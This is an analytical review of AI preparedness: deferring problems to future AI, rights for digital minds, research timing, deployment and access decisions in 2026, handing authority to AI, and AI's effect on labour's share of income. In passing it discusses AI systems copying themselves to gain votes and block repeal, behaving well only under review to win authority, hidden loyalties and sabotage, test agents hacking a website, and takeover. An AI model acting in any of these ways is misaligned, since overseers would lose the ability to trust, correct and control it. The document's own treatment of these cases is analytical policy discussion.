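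Dickens considers the possibility that AI will arrive late enough for the work to succeed but soon enough that people must start now, and thinks it unlikely because it is rather specific. On Ord's figures, though, it isn't very unlikely. Ord gives about a 20% chance of transformative AI within five years and a 50% chance by 2038, so there is roughly a 30% chance that it arrives between 2031 and 2038. A five-year project started now would finish in time in all of those cases, but not if the AI Futures Project is right about 2027.

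The dilemma also assumes that a problem is either solved or unsolved. A temporary ban on interstellar probes would do little to settle who should own the stars, but it could keep the question open until AI can help. Dickens allows for this kind of work and suggests that people could try to make it more likely that AI will be able to help. But Dickens leans towards slowing AI development instead, which would give people more time for all of these problems. That is a serious alternative for anyone who thinks a slowdown is achievable, and it doesn't require knowing the right rules for digital minds in advance.

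### Nanotechnology

MacAskill and Moorhouse expect nanotechnology, which builds materials and machines with molecular precision, to come late in the period of rapid technological change, and they see limited value in preparing for it now. They say the same about technology for shaping human preferences.

Whether people should prepare for nanotechnology now depends on whether superintelligence arrives first, and hardly at all on the dates. If superintelligence comes in 2030 and nanotechnology in 2031, people still get a year of superintelligent advice on how to handle it. If nanotechnology somehow came first, preparing now would be justified, because MacAskill and Moorhouse also list it as a possible source of new weapons. Even if superintelligence is expected first, they want at least a few people to become experts in nanotechnology, since it could affect other problems. This seems right,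 because employing a few experts costs little.

### The legal status of digital minds

Digital minds are AI systems or simulated people whose experiences or interests might matter morally. Companies may create vast numbers of them before anyone knows whether they are conscious. By then, many businesses might depend on owning digital minds and would presumably resist any law that gave those minds rights.

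AI advice is also less trustworthy on the moral status of AI than on most subjects. MacAskill and Moorhouse expect commercial pressure in two directions, because customers will want companions that seem to have feelings, while developers will have reasons to train systems to deny being sentient or to say they enjoy serving people. Someone who asks even a very capable AI system about its moral status may therefore learn only what its developer wanted it to say.

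People can probably leave the science of consciousness to advanced AI, or at least have little choice but to leave most of it. But they could adopt some narrow rules without settling it. MacAskill and Moorhouse suggest considering a ban on simulating living people without their consent, and a requirement that sentient digital minds be able to express a wish to leave their circumstances. They also discuss rights for such minds to own property and make contracts.

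Some rights would be dangerous to grant early. If every copy of an AI system had a vote, the system that copied itself fastest would gain most of the political power and could then vote against any repeal. MacAskill and Moorhouse warn that some other rights could also make an AI takeover easier. They think the most important work for now is research on which rights would be desirable and when. If governments do act early, they should prefer rules that a later government could withdraw.

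### Animal welfare after arrival

Campaigning against factory farming helps animals alive today, but factory farming may not last long after transformative AI arrives. Dickens thinks a technologically advanced civilisation could make meat more cheaply without animals. Developing that technology resembles drug discovery, in that AI would probably do the research much faster than people can. Dickens doubts the value of plans that assume AI transforms technology but leaves farms as they are.

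Choosing which values to give AI systems is harder to defer, because developers are already doing it and later systems may inherit those values. Dickens recommends persuading companies to train language models to take animal welfare into account. This looks feasible, since at least one leading company already uses an animal welfare benchmark. But the effect might not last, because Dickens doesn't expect current training methods to work on superintelligence, whether the goal is concern for animals or anything else.

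Dickens's case for work on AI and animals starts from a guess that an AI aligned with humans has an 80% chance of being good for animals, which leaves a 20% chance of a bad outcome. This work receives less than 5% of AI safety resources, according to an estimate in the review's summary. If the value of an extra dollar is proportional to what is at stake divided by current spending, the animal work scores at least 0.20/0.05 = 4, while all other AI safety work scores about 1 (1/0.95), even if the other risks were certain to happen without it. The calculation assumes that a future that is bad for animals is as great a loss as an AI takeover, and that money buys equal progress on both. Dickens calls the argument "extremely basic", and it is probably better as a reason to look into the area than as an estimate of what a donation would achieve.

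### Open questions in ethics

Population ethics, the study of how to compare futures containing different numbers of people, seems an ideal subject to defer. Philosophers have argued about it for decades, and another ten years of human effort might add little to what AI could work out later. It doesn't matter much whether the answer comes in 2035 or 2045, as long as nobody makes an irreversible decision that depends on it first.

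Philosophers can't check an answer the way mathematicians can check a proof. Forethought expects AI to remain worse at philosophy and strategy than at skills that are easier to train, because correct answers are hard to produce, few people can judge them well, and the training data contains few excellent examples. An AI might give a fluent but mistaken argument about the value of future people, and a government in a hurry might accept it.

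*AI things that are perhaps as important as human-controlled AI* (2024) distinguishes three ways to prepare AI for difficult philosophical questions: improving its reasoning about them in general, improving its reasoning on particular topics, and training it to hold particular views. The essay treats the third as a possible last resort, although it would be the easiest. It also suggests training AI to recognise when it is relying mainly on intuition and to defer to humans in those cases.

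People can therefore leave most of the answers for later, but they should start improving AI's philosophical judgement and choosing who will check its work before anyone relies on that judgement. If AI makes its developers' moral assumptions seem obvious, later generations may never reconsider them.

### Early preparation and late research

*The timing of labour aimed at reducing existential risk* (Ord, 2014) asks when people should do different kinds of work on existential risks, the threats that could destroy humanity's long-term future. Its main reason to delay is "nearsightedness", meaning that the further away a danger is, the harder it is to see what form it will take and how to prevent it. Someone who starts early could spend ten years on the wrong danger, or on research that other people would have done anyway.

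Ord gave four reasons to start some work early. A change of direction does more good the sooner it happens. Skills and better organisation are useful for longer if people develop them early. A movement's growth compounds, so an early hour spent building it might produce a hundred hours of work later. Some research also has many stages that people must complete in order, although Ord was least sure how much this mattered.

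Ord thought that researching a specific danger in 2014 could easily be worth less than a tenth as much as doing the same research later, and that work on growth or direction could be worth ten times as much if done early. Together, these rough guesses imply a hundredfold difference between kinds of work. Ord therefore favoured general preparation for about a decade, followed by more direct research.

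That decade is over, and Ord's reasoning now favours much more direct work than it did in 2014, at least for anyone who expects AI soon. A movement growing 20% a year becomes about 95 times as large in 25 years but only 1.7 times as large in three. His reasoning also supports deferral less than it first seems to, because by "later" he meant closer to the danger but still before it, whereas deferral can mean waiting until the danger has arrived and hoping that AI will deal with it.

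Ord thinks there may still be time for slow projects. In *Broad Timelines*, Ord estimates that a book takes about five years to have much effect, including writing and publication. With a 20% chance of transformative AI within five years, the book has an 80% chance of being in time. Ord once thought it was too late to write another book but now considers that argument weaker than it seemed. Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026) recommends considering the probability of each arrival date and how much a strategy would achieve if AI arrived then. A project that would probably finish too late can still be worth starting if it would do enough good in the cases where it finishes in time.

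### Preparing for a world nobody can predict

Nearsightedness also supports a broader objection to preparation, that the world after arrival may be too strange for most plans to be useful. A lawyer who drafts property rules for digital people in 2026 may be writing for courts that won't exist. MacAskill and Moorhouse concede much of this, saying that many of the main challenges in their sped-up 20th century would have been impossible to foresee, even for somebody trying hard.

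They reply that a lot of preparation is cheap and useful in many different futures, such as training officials to use AI or helping institutions make better decisions. This is a good answer for general preparation, but a weaker one for treaties and laws, which need specific wording. This is also a problem for their own view, because the examples that most need early action, like norms for weapons and claims in space, often need specific wording too.

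One way to deal with this is to make rules conditional. MacAskill and Moorhouse suggest that restrictions on claiming resources in space could take effect only after an intelligence explosion has begun, or after the space economy reaches 1% of the size of Earth's. Policymakers then wouldn't have to predict when that will happen, but they would still have to guess what sort of rule will make sense at that point.

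### Unfinished research

Nesov defends starting research that people may have no hope of finishing. Suppose a theory of how AI agents should make decisions would take humans decades, but AIs that can do research arrive in three years. Those AIs could complete a theory that humans had begun. Without one, humans would have to rely more on the AIs' own judgement about what to study. Nesov mainly has theoretical subjects like this in mind, since research on how current language models work is more likely to be useful immediately.

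Leaving theory to advanced AI works only if somebody assigns AI systems to work on it. Nikola Jurkovic argued that AI companies' leaders may ignore research they don't respect, so human researchers should put more effort into building credibility and a widely accepted account of why the work matters. Jurkovic also advised delaying projects that need a lot of engineering until AI makes engineering much easier. John Wentworth disagreed that the companies were so important, arguing that outsiders can already use nearly the best models for their own research. Thane Ruthenis answered that companies might stop selling their best models, and that if progress accelerates, a 90-day lead could become a huge difference in ability.

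Charbel-Raphaël, another commenter, thought short timelines probably make long-horizon research about ten times less useful. Theory takes time away from work on regulation and the safety of existing systems, and an unfinished theory that points in the wrong direction could mislead the AI that later builds on it. Charbel-Raphaël also suspected that Nesov's argument appeals to theorists because it justifies what they already do.

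Nesov shows that unfinished work can have some value, but not that it is more valuable than the alternatives. A decision theorist with no other relevant skills should perhaps write down the open problems clearly and explain how to recognise a good answer. If AI is three years away, someone who also has other relevant skills could probably do more good by using those.

### Forethought's projects

Forethought's March 2026 list, *Concrete Projects in AGI Preparedness*, proposes eight projects, roughly in order of how excited Forethought is about them. The verdicts in the table come from applying the questions above, not from Forethought.

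| Project | What it would do | Does it need to start early? |
|---|---|---|
| AI character evaluation | Check whether AI systems behave well and follow their developers' published rules | Yes, because developers are choosing these traits now |
| Automated macrostrategy | Make AI better at philosophy and large strategic questions | Yes, if early work really speeds this up |
| AI security assessment | Look for sabotage and hidden loyalties in AI models | Yes, because a secretly loyal model could help someone seize power |
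| Deals with AI systems | Reward misaligned AI systems for revealing themselves and helping with alignment | Yes, because the offer is useful only before AI can take over |
| Tools for collective reasoning | Build better assistants, forecasts and records of whether public figures were right | Partly, because companies may build many of them anyway |
| Tools for coordination | Help people negotiate, and verify agreements without exposing secrets | Partly, with the best case in arms control |
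| Space governance institute | Study how AI and space affect each other, and propose rules | Uncertain, because space may matter only later |
| Coalition of AI researchers | Organise joint action if developers cross agreed red lines | Yes, because researchers lose their influence once AI can do their jobs |

Automated macrostrategy is an attempt to make deferral work. Forethought thinks training data, tests and better ways of organising AI researchers might make useful AI strategists available three to six months earlier. If a century of progress happens in a decade, six months contains about five years of progress at the old rate, so the gain could be large. But this estimate of the head start is a guess, and Forethought thinks useful training data would need dozens of times more human ratings than an existing dataset of conceptual arguments. It also suggests being ready to spend far more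 than $100 million on running the AI systems.

The deals project depends on AI systems believing the offer. Forethought proposes an organisation that never lies to AI systems, keeps small promises to them in public, and holds money for them in escrow. The organisation would need to start early because a reputation for keeping promises takes time to build. It is unclear whether a misaligned system would accept such a deal, and Forethought recommends research on when models reveal their aims in return for a promised reward.

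The coalition is last on Forethought's list, but it has one of the clearest deadlines. Technical staff are hard to replace today, so a company could not easily ignore a threat to leave. Once AI can do all the research, it could. Forethought suggests starting with demands that few people would oppose, such as requiring a government AI project to build systems that refuse to help with blatant power grabs. It also warns that the coalition could backfire, or become less relevant if it takes on too many other causes.

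## Decisions about deployment: who uses advanced AI, for what, and with what authority

Several of Forethought's projects aim to influence what companies and governments do with a capable AI system once they have one. After the system is built, its owner still has to choose who may use it, what work it does, what it will refuse to do, and what it may decide without approval. These deployment decisions recur with every new model, so they can still be changed after transformative AI arrives, as long as anyone is still free to choose differently.

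The four choices fall to different people, and some are much easier to take back than others.

| Choice | Who decides | What people can take back | What goes wrong at either extreme |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access | Developers, and increasingly governments | Access through a company's servers, but not published weights | Wide release helps attackers; tight restriction gives a few firms and officials a huge advantage |
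| Tasks | Whoever controls the computing power | Next month's work, but not the time already lost | With too little work on defence, dangers come first; with too much, cures come late and careless rivals catch up |
| Character and limits | Developers, under pressure from large customers | The next version, while people still control its training | An obedient system helps a dictator as readily as anyone else; a stubborn one resists legitimate correction |
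| Authority | Anyone who relies on the system, from drivers to legislatures | Any grant that people can still manage without | Too little can cost lives; too much leaves people unable to overrule the system |

### The deployment problem

*Racing through a minefield* (Karnofsky, 2022), published a few weeks after ChatGPT came out, described a trade-off that affects all four choices and called it the deployment problem. In this problem, a company is about to build an extremely powerful AI system but can't reliably tell whether the system is safe. Deploying it quickly could cause a global catastrophe, but if the company waits, a less careful one may deploy something worse. Karnofsky compared this to a race through a minefield in which any mine could endanger all the racers.

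The hope was that careful developers would together always be strong enough to contain careless ones. They would have to keep up with competitors while sharing what they learned about safety, guarding their models against theft, and making deals with rivals to slow down. Once they were confident that a system was safe, they should deploy it urgently, because it could help protect everyone from other people's systems. Karnofsky doubted that ordinary commercial incentives would produce much of this.

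In principle, a developer should deploy a system if holding it back is riskier than using it. Karnofsky warned that developers would be biased towards thinking their own systems safer than other people's. Suppose each of two companies puts the risk of catastrophe at 5% for its own system and 20% for its rival's. Each thinks that deploying first would let it contain the other, and that if it waits, the other has an even chance of deploying. Waiting then seems to carry a 10% risk, so both deploy, each believing it has chosen the safer option. If the true risk is 15% for each system, and the two risks are independent, the chance of at least one catastrophe is 1 − 0.85², or about 28%.

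In 2022, Karnofsky sketched a path in which companies would first make voluntary commitments, and regulation and treaties would eventually follow. But in the summer of 2026, the US government intervened directly. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) reported that it had acted twice in about five weeks to restrict or delay access to leading models, while the heads of Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic published calls for regulation. Later in July, more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies signed a petition for international tools to slow development if AI begins to advance beyond human control.

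Karnofsky has since joined Anthropic. In a July 2025 interview with Robert Wiblin, he rejected the common view that every developer wishes it could slow down but feels forced to race. If he is right, deals between companies will solve less of the problem than one might hope, because some companies wouldn't want them.

Deployment has also become harder to treat as a single step. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing hacked Hugging Face, a site where developers share models. A company can therefore cause harm with a system it hasn't released. The AI policy researcher Helen Toner argues that public release should not be the main safety checkpoint, since companies want to launch fast and will push for quick pre-release tests. She would prefer regular assessments, perhaps every quarter, of the most capable models inside each company, according to Axios' *Anthropic-U.S. battle highlights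 AI power struggle* (2026).

### Wide release and restricted access

Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, argued in July that giving people broad access to "personal superintelligence" would guard against a few companies and governments controlling the future. The day before, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had called for mandatory safety testing and for tighter controls on the chips and copying techniques that help China develop powerful open-weight models, which anyone can download. He did not back a blanket ban, according to *AI's manifesto war* (Axios, 2026).

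Zuckerberg's argument works best if defending with AI is about as easy as attacking with it. If one person with a model can do damage that a thousand people with the same model can't prevent, equal access doesn't make anyone safe. Similarly, the argument for restriction depends on whoever controls access being trustworthy.

Anthropic has tried a compromise. By June 2026 it had two versions of one system, Claude Mythos 5 and the publicly accessible Claude Fable 5 (Brennan Center, 2026), and it kept this arrangement for version 5.2 in November. Anyone can use Fable, which has strong safeguards in cybersecurity and biology, while organisations working in cybersecurity or biomedical research can apply for Mythos. This gives defenders the more useful tool, but it leaves a private company to decide which organisations qualify.

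The US government took a similar approach in *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, an executive order of 2 June 2026. The National Security Agency uses a classified test of hacking ability to decide which systems are "covered frontier models". Developers can then give the government access for up to 30 days before other trusted partners receive the model, and can work with officials to choose those partners. Agencies must also make it easier for organisations such as rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities to get defensive tools. The scheme is voluntary, and one clause rules out using it as authority for mandatory licensing.

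Ten days later the Commerce Department imposed export controls on Mythos 5 and Fable 5. The controls barred foreigners from using Fable 5, and the public lost access to it altogether. The department lifted them on 30 June. By then OpenAI had agreed, at the government's request, to release GPT-5.6 only to a small group of partners, whose identities it shared with officials. The administration approved a broad release in July.

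Adam Conner, who works on technology policy at the Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, argues that these steps amount to a licensing system that Congress never authorised. *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, which he wrote for the center, gives a hypothetical example in which the government secretly makes the Republican National Committee a trusted partner before an election and leaves out the Democratic one. The administration finished its framework in August but did not publish it. *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration’s New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (Conner, 2026), published by Lawfare in October, points out that this left unclear which models the framework covers, who may see it, and whether it prevents companies from sharing models with other governments.

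Other critics object to how the government acted in June. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* calls the decision arbitrary because it followed no formal test or agreed threshold and came after customers had started to rely on the model. An essay on the Harvard Law Review's blog argues that export law fits the case poorly, partly because the administration had dropped a planned rule covering model weights in 2025. The Cato Institute's *We’re Setting Guardrails on AI, but What About the Government?* reports that a White House official said the government will probably use such controls again on a company that does not "cooperate".

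Conner accepts that a government may sometimes need to stop a dangerous model. He wants Congress to create a temporary power to do so, with mandatory disclosure, court review and possibly a congressional override. This seems better than an unlimited power or none. The June controls lasted 18 days, so a government can reverse such a decision quickly, but the law it used did not require it to.

Governments can't reverse the release of weights in the same way. Khawam (2026) notes in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* that developers lose control of a model once they publish its weights. A company that withholds weights can still publish them later. This asymmetry is a good reason to begin with narrow access and widen it over time.

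Those with early access may come to like being the only ones who have it. If they gain enough power during that time, they could refuse to share the system at all, and the restriction could lead to lock-in. A head start for defenders is therefore safer if it ends on a fixed date than if it ends only when those who benefit agree. The order's 30-day limit is useful for this reason, but it covers only the government's own head start, not how long trusted partners may have a model before the public does.

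### Assigning AI labour to defence

Once AI can do research, whoever controls the computing power decides much of what gets researched. For now, AI companies and their largest customers control most of that power, though governments could direct some of the AI research and donors could pay for some of it.

One principle for using advanced AI is differential technological development. *Notes on Differential Technological Development* (Nielsen, 2024) describes this as holding back dangerous technologies while speeding up those that improve safety, and traces the term to a 2002 paper by the philosopher Nick Bostrom. Differential intellectual development is a broader version that also covers research and ideas.

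Forethought's *AI Tools for Existential Security* (2025) applies this principle to AI itself. It recommends tools for collective reasoning and coordination, like those on Forethought's later project list. It also recommends tools for particular dangers, such as AI that could screen for attempts to make new pandemic viruses, detect an outbreak early enough to contain it, or protect AI models from theft.

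A remedy may be of little use if it arrives after the danger. Software security is the clearest current example. Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures, describes in the company's *The Silent Consensus* how AI systems in October found critical flaws in some of the internet's core infrastructure. Defenders need to find and repair such flaws before attackers use them to break in. The June executive order created a clearinghouse to coordinate the search for flaws and the distribution of repairs.

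A simple model shows when defence comes first. Suppose a danger appears after C units of AI research, its remedy needs D units, and a share s of all the relevant AI research goes to the remedy. The remedy comes first if

s / (1 − s) > D / C.

If the remedy needs half as much work as the danger, for instance, it comes first as long as it receives more than a third of the labour. Having more AI researchers brings both dates forward, but only a larger share of the labour can put the remedy ahead.

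This is too optimistic because it leaves out the time people need to put the remedy into use. Suppose C is 100, D is 50, and the labour is split equally. With 10 units of research a month, the remedy is ready in month 10 and the danger appears in month 20. If installing the remedy takes four months, it is in place six months before the danger. With 50 units a month, the remedy is ready in month 2 and the danger appears in month 4, but installation takes until month 6. The faster research leaves people exposed for two months, even though the same share of it goes to defence.

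Defence has many of these slow steps, such as getting hospitals to install updates and the public to trust a new warning system. Forethought recommends dealing with some of them in advance by building better interfaces, preparing institutions to adopt the tools, and collecting the specialised data that AI systems will need. The need for this preparation is probably the strongest reason to act early on AI labour.

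How much an outside group can speed things up is less clear. Forethought expects companies to build the most profitable tools anyway, so extra effort might bring those forward by only weeks or months, while it might bring neglected ones forward by many months or even years. It nevertheless suggested in 2025 that about 30% of people working on existential risk should focus on such tools, and that more than half might do so eventually. The argument supports moving some people into this work, but it doesn't really establish a figure that high.

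This approach is attractive partly because a single group can build a useful tool without anyone's consent, whereas delaying a dangerous technology usually takes an agreement. But the share s in the model covers all developers, so a company with a tenth of the world's AI labour that spends half of it on defence adds only five percentage points to s. In Forethought's *International AI projects should promote differential AI development*, MacAskill suggests that any future international AI project should work on speeding up helpful capabilities, an idea he notes earlier proposals, including his own, had overlooked.

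Some defensive tools are themselves dangerous. Tools that help groups coordinate could help a small clique take and keep power, and tools for making binding commitments could make threats more credible or lock in a decision that people later regret. Forethought thinks that automating alignment research early enough could decide whether safety keeps pace with capability, but Amodei warns that people may not be able to trust the results. The researchers who check the work could then become the bottleneck.

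### A model's character and limits

Developers mostly decide how their models behave and what the models will refuse to do. A dispute between Anthropic and the US Defense Department tested the limits of that power. During contract negotiations, Anthropic asked the military not to use Claude for fully autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. In February 2026, President Trump told federal agencies to stop using the company's technology, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth moved to label the company a supply-chain risk. One court permanently blocked a key designation, while an appeals court upheld another that lets the department remove Anthropic's products from its systems (Harris and Cho, *US Federal Government And Anthropic*).

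Anthropic gave different reasons for the two exceptions. It said that current models were not reliable enough for fully autonomous weapons, and that mass domestic surveillance violated fundamental rights. Better models could remove the first objection but not the second. Amodei has said that democracies may one day need fully autonomous weapons if their adversaries deploy them first. It would help if developers stated which of their limits are provisional and what evidence would lead them to lift those limits, since otherwise customers can't tell a safety precaution from a moral position.

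The dispute also shows that a company's limits apply only to its own models. According to Harris and Cho, the Pentagon had approved AI from Google, xAI and six other companies for classified systems by May. So a limit that matters for the long-run future, such as refusing to help with a coup, has to apply to every capable system a would-be dictator could use instead.

Giving either the government or the developer final authority carries risks. A government that controls a model's character could demand political bias as a condition of release, which worries both Conner and the Cato Institute. A private developer with full control can overrule an elected government on defence. A model that holds too firmly to its own values could resist both of them. Anthropic says it trains Claude not to undermine human oversight, which should make later correction easier but also makes the quality of the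 overseers more important.

For now, developers can correct a bad trait in the next version. This may become harder as models do more of the work of building their successors. Claude wrote more than 90% of the contributions to Anthropic's codebase in September, according to the company's filing for its stock market listing, quoted in The Straits Times' *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to ‘surrender’ free will to AI*. People who no longer read most of the code have fewer chances to notice problems, although writing code is not the same as choosing a successor's values.

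### The dispute over handing decisions to AI

In November 2026, AI company leaders argued publicly about how much authority to give superintelligent systems. Mills (2026), in *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency*, reported that some Anthropic employees agree that humanity will hand over authority to such systems, and in many cases should. Supporters of this view often point to self-driving cars. They argue that if statistics show the cars are safer than human drivers, people should drive much less, and that once AI is demonstrably better at preventing disasters, refusing to let it decide would lead to avoidable deaths.

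Rival executives had already objected to the idea, without naming Anthropic. Alexandr Wang, who leads AI at Meta, wrote, "We should not be okay with a 'handover' of society to AI." Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, called a gradual handover a "terrible idea" (Castro, 2026, *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI*). He also said that curing cancer in exchange for all human control over the future would be a "terrible sales pitch".

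Amodei replied on the day of the report that it was "absurd" to suggest he wanted people to surrender their free will. Advocates of autocracy have claimed for millennia that it makes better or faster decisions than democracy. Amodei doubts this, but argues that people should not give up self-determination even if it is true, and that the argument against autocracy "applies word for word against governance by AI". NDTV Profit's *Dario Amodei Calls 'Human Free Will' Claims About AI 'Absurd'* reproduces the post, in which he distinguishes governing society from tasks such as driving a car or designing a cancer drug. He favours automating many kinds of tasks but would consider slowing some of this automation to protect jobs, and he thinks it would be unsafe for Claude to build successive leading models without meaningful human supervision.

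This distinction fits some of his earlier remarks better than others. In February Amodei said that society would want to turn "life-critical, safety-critical cases" over to AI, which could just mean driving or surgery. But in a 2024 essay he described a possible economy in which AI systems distribute resources based on their judgement of what makes sense to reward in people. That is much closer to governing than to driving, even if the AI derives its judgements from human values, as Amodei suggested it could.

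The leaders disagree less than their quarrel suggests. All three reject giving AI control of society, and their companies all sell systems that do more and more work unsupervised. Amodei accused unnamed rivals of repeating slogans about human control without changing their products. This is a little unfair to OpenAI, which has made a specific proposal. Its *People must remain in control of the future* calls for limits on how intelligent AI may become relative to people, and for developers to show they have adequate safeguards before passing each capability threshold. The company also paused training of its most capable models in September. But there is still no agreement on where the limits should be, and a company acting alone may lose ground to its rivals.

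Ball's essay, which gives his own views and not OpenAI's, identifies a harder problem. He imagines a company whose AI systems do research, negotiate contracts and allocate capital better than people, even those with AI assistants. Human managers then only slow the company down, so its owners have a strong incentive to let the AI run it. If firms throughout the economy do the same, people lose control of commerce without anyone deciding to give it up. Amodei's distinction offers little protection against this, because each firm is only automating tasks.

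Ball calls the expectation that AI will take over from people in this way the "silent consensus". He told a Harvard audience that people share it because they think the outcome is inevitable, not because they think it is good, according to The Harvard Crimson's *OpenAI Executive Dean Ball Rejects “Silent Consensus” That AI Will Sideline Humans* (2026). An unnamed lab employee in Teslo's *Handing over humanity* (2026) takes this view, saying that he doesn't prefer rule by AI but can see no other option once superintelligence exists. In *Being Against Handoverism*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz says he thinks most AI leaders know that people don't want a handover but have no workable alternative. The only better plan he knows of is not to build superintelligence.

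### Temporary and revocable authority

A partial alternative is to give AI systems authority for a limited time, or on terms that let people take it back. The case for this is strongest while nobody can tell how trustworthy a system is. Suppose a government is deciding whether to let an AI run its electricity grid for 30 years. There is a 90% chance that the system is as good as it looks and does 1 unit of good a year, and a 10% chance that it has a hidden fault and does 20 units of harm a year. An irrevocable 30-year grant has an expected value of 0.9 × 30 − 0.1 × 600, or −33. If the government instead reviews the system after a year and withdraws it if it is faulty, the expected value rises to 0.9 × 30 − 0.1 × 20, or 25, assuming the review always catches the fault.

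But if the review finds the fault only half the time, the expected value is −4, and the government would do better to keep its human operators. A system that behaves well whenever people examine it would be worse still, because its clean record would encourage them to give it more authority.

People must also be able to act on what they find. A grid operator could keep the legal right to switch off the AI long after the last engineer who could run the grid without it has retired. Giving the AI control would then be practically irreversible in the same sense as adopting electricity. Citizens could likewise keep the power to overrule an AI by voting but not know when to use it if, as the historian Yuval Noah Harari fears, nobody understands finance, politics or science any more within 5 to 20 years.

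A fixed end date helps with some of this, because the AI's authority then lapses unless people renew it, rather than continuing until they revoke it. The competitive pressure Ball describes would still push firms to renew every time, so an individual firm can't do much about it. Governments would probably have to set the same limits for all competing firms, and for the largest industries they would need agreement with other countries.

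In a few cases, making an AI system's authority easy to withdraw would defeat the purpose of granting it. Two countries might let an AI system enforce a treaty between them because neither trusts the other to do it. If either could dismiss the system at will, the arrangement would offer no more security than a promise. They could instead make the system's authority revocable only with both governments' consent. Starting with a short-term treaty would be wise.

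For most other grants of authority, the main cost of keeping them revocable is paying to maintain human skills that seem unnecessary. Airlines do this on a small scale when they train pilots to fly by hand in aircraft that mostly fly themselves. A legislature that wants to be able to take back control of courts, power grids or research laboratories would have to keep enough people in practice at running them, even during the years when the AI is performing well and the expense is hardest to defend.

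## Dividing income, capital and computing power when AI does most of the work

Somebody has to be willing to pay to keep people in practice at jobs that AI does better, and to support people who have no job. Most adults now live on wages, which employers pay because they need the work. If AI can do nearly all of that work, most income will go to whoever owns the AI systems, the computers that run them and the other inputs to production, unless governments or owners decide to share it.

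### How income moves from workers to owners

Economists often describe production with a formula that combines capital (machines, buildings, software) and labour. A common version is

Y = K^0.36 × L^0.64,

where Y is output, K is capital and L is labour. In a competitive market, employers pay each worker roughly what one more worker would add to output. With this formula, total pay for labour then always comes to 64% of output.

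Suppose an economy has 100 units of capital, 100 workers and an output of 100. Companies then add 900 AI workers, each able to do anything a person can, which raises the total number of workers to 1,000.

| | Before AI | With 900 AI workers | With 900 AI workers and ten times the capital |
|---|---|---|---|
| Output | 100 | 437 | 1,000 |
| Human pay | 64 | 28 | 64 |
| Owners' income | 36 | 409 | 936 |
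| Human share of income | 64% | 6.4% | 6.4% |

Labour, human and AI together, still earns 64% of output after AI arrives. But people do only a tenth of it, so they receive 6.4% of output and the rest of labour's share goes to the owners of the AI. In the middle column, wages also fall by more than half because each worker has less machinery to use. In the last column, wages recover completely, but the human share stays at 6.4%. Pay could therefore hold steady for years while almost all the growth went to owners.

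The example assumes that people and AI are perfect substitutes. *The Windfall Clause* (O'Keefe, Cihon and colleagues, 2020) explains that the outcome depends on the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily producers can switch between automated and human labour. If it is below 1, people do tasks that the machines still need and wages rise as automation spreads, but if it is above 1, the share of income paid as wages falls. Average wages have risen through two centuries of automation, but Epoch AI's *AGI could drive wages below subsistence level* warns that this pattern may not hold for a technology that can replace workers in every task. If an AI does a $60,000 job for $3,000 a year, a person who wants the job must accept about $3,000 or find a customer who prefers a human.

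In *The Economics of Transformative AI*, a research summary for the US National Bureau of Economic Research, the economist Anton Korinek writes that AI could make labour plentiful again. Before the Industrial Revolution, land was scarce and labour was cheap. Machines then made labour the scarce input, and living standards in rich countries rose about twentyfold. In scenarios where transformative AI arrives within 5 or 20 years, Korinek and Donghyun Suh find that output grows more than tenfold while wages collapse. Land, raw materials and perhaps energy would become relatively more valuable, so owning an AI company might not be the only way to benefit.

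### The current fall in workers' share

American workers' share of income is already at a record low. In the third quarter of 2026, pay and benefits made up 49.6% of US gross domestic income, the total that workers, businesses and everyone else earn. Hindustan Times' *Who Is—and Who Isn’t—Getting the Biggest Piece of the Booming Economy*, a syndicated Wall Street Journal article, reports that the share peaked at about 58% in 1970 and that 2026 will probably be the first year below half since 1929. Total income is about $33 trillion a year, so the drop from 58% to 49.6% amounts to nearly $2.8 trillion a year.

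Most of the usual explanations for the fall in labor's share of income are older than modern AI. They include cheap computers, imports, weaker unions, lower taxes on capital and the growth of a few very productive firms. But the share has also fallen quickly in the past few years. On a different measure from the New York Fed, it went from 57.7% in early 2020 to 54.1% in early 2026, according to CBS News' *This number helps explain why many Americans are down on the economy*.

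AI could have contributed to the recent fall in labour's share of income by lowering pay. Loukas Karabarbounis, an economist at the University of Minnesota, points out that AI can do some tasks that highly paid workers used to do. A computer science graduate might still find a job, but for less pay than expected, which would reduce labour's share without adding to unemployment.

AI has also raised profits. Technology companies, which employ few people, now make about 30% of the earnings of the S&P 500, an index of large American companies, up from less than 20% before the pandemic. These profits can reduce labour's share of income even if AI hasn't replaced any workers. When a chipmaker makes large profits from the construction of data centres, labour's share falls whether or not the data centres turn out to be useful.

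S&P Global (2026) names AI as a leading contributor to the fall in workers' share of income since the pandemic. *The false panic over workers declining share of income*, from the technology think tank ITIF, attributes part of the fall to housing. Between early 2015 and early 2026, wages and salaries rose 68%, while rental income, which includes the rent homeowners notionally pay themselves, rose 92%. But housing can't explain all of this, because workers' share of income within corporations also fell, from 77.8% at the start of 2020 to 71.3% in early 2026, according to an Economic Policy Institute analysis cited by CBS News. AI probably explains some of the recent decline, but these figures don't separate its effect from other causes. If AI had replaced most labour, the human share would be closer to the 6% in the example than to 50%.

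### Why capital might bring more power

The writer L Rudolf L argues that owners of capital, which includes data centres and factories as well as money, would gain power as well as income. At present, results are hard to buy because talent is rare and hard for outsiders to judge, and many of the best people care more about their own projects than about pay. Jeff Bezos had $4.7 billion in 2000, the year he started the rocket company Blue Origin. It had much better funding than SpaceX for most of its history, but SpaceX still left it far behind. Talent would be easier to buy if AI supplied it, because anyone with enough computing power could run copies of the best researcher. A venture capital fund could launch hundreds of companies without having to find founders for them.

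States would meanwhile need their people less. Since the Industrial Revolution, a government that wanted a strong country has needed educated workers, prosperous customers and soldiers who would obey orders. Citizens could strike, and they could truthfully argue that spending on schools would pay for itself. Once AI runs the economy and the army, a government could ignore its citizens without becoming weaker.

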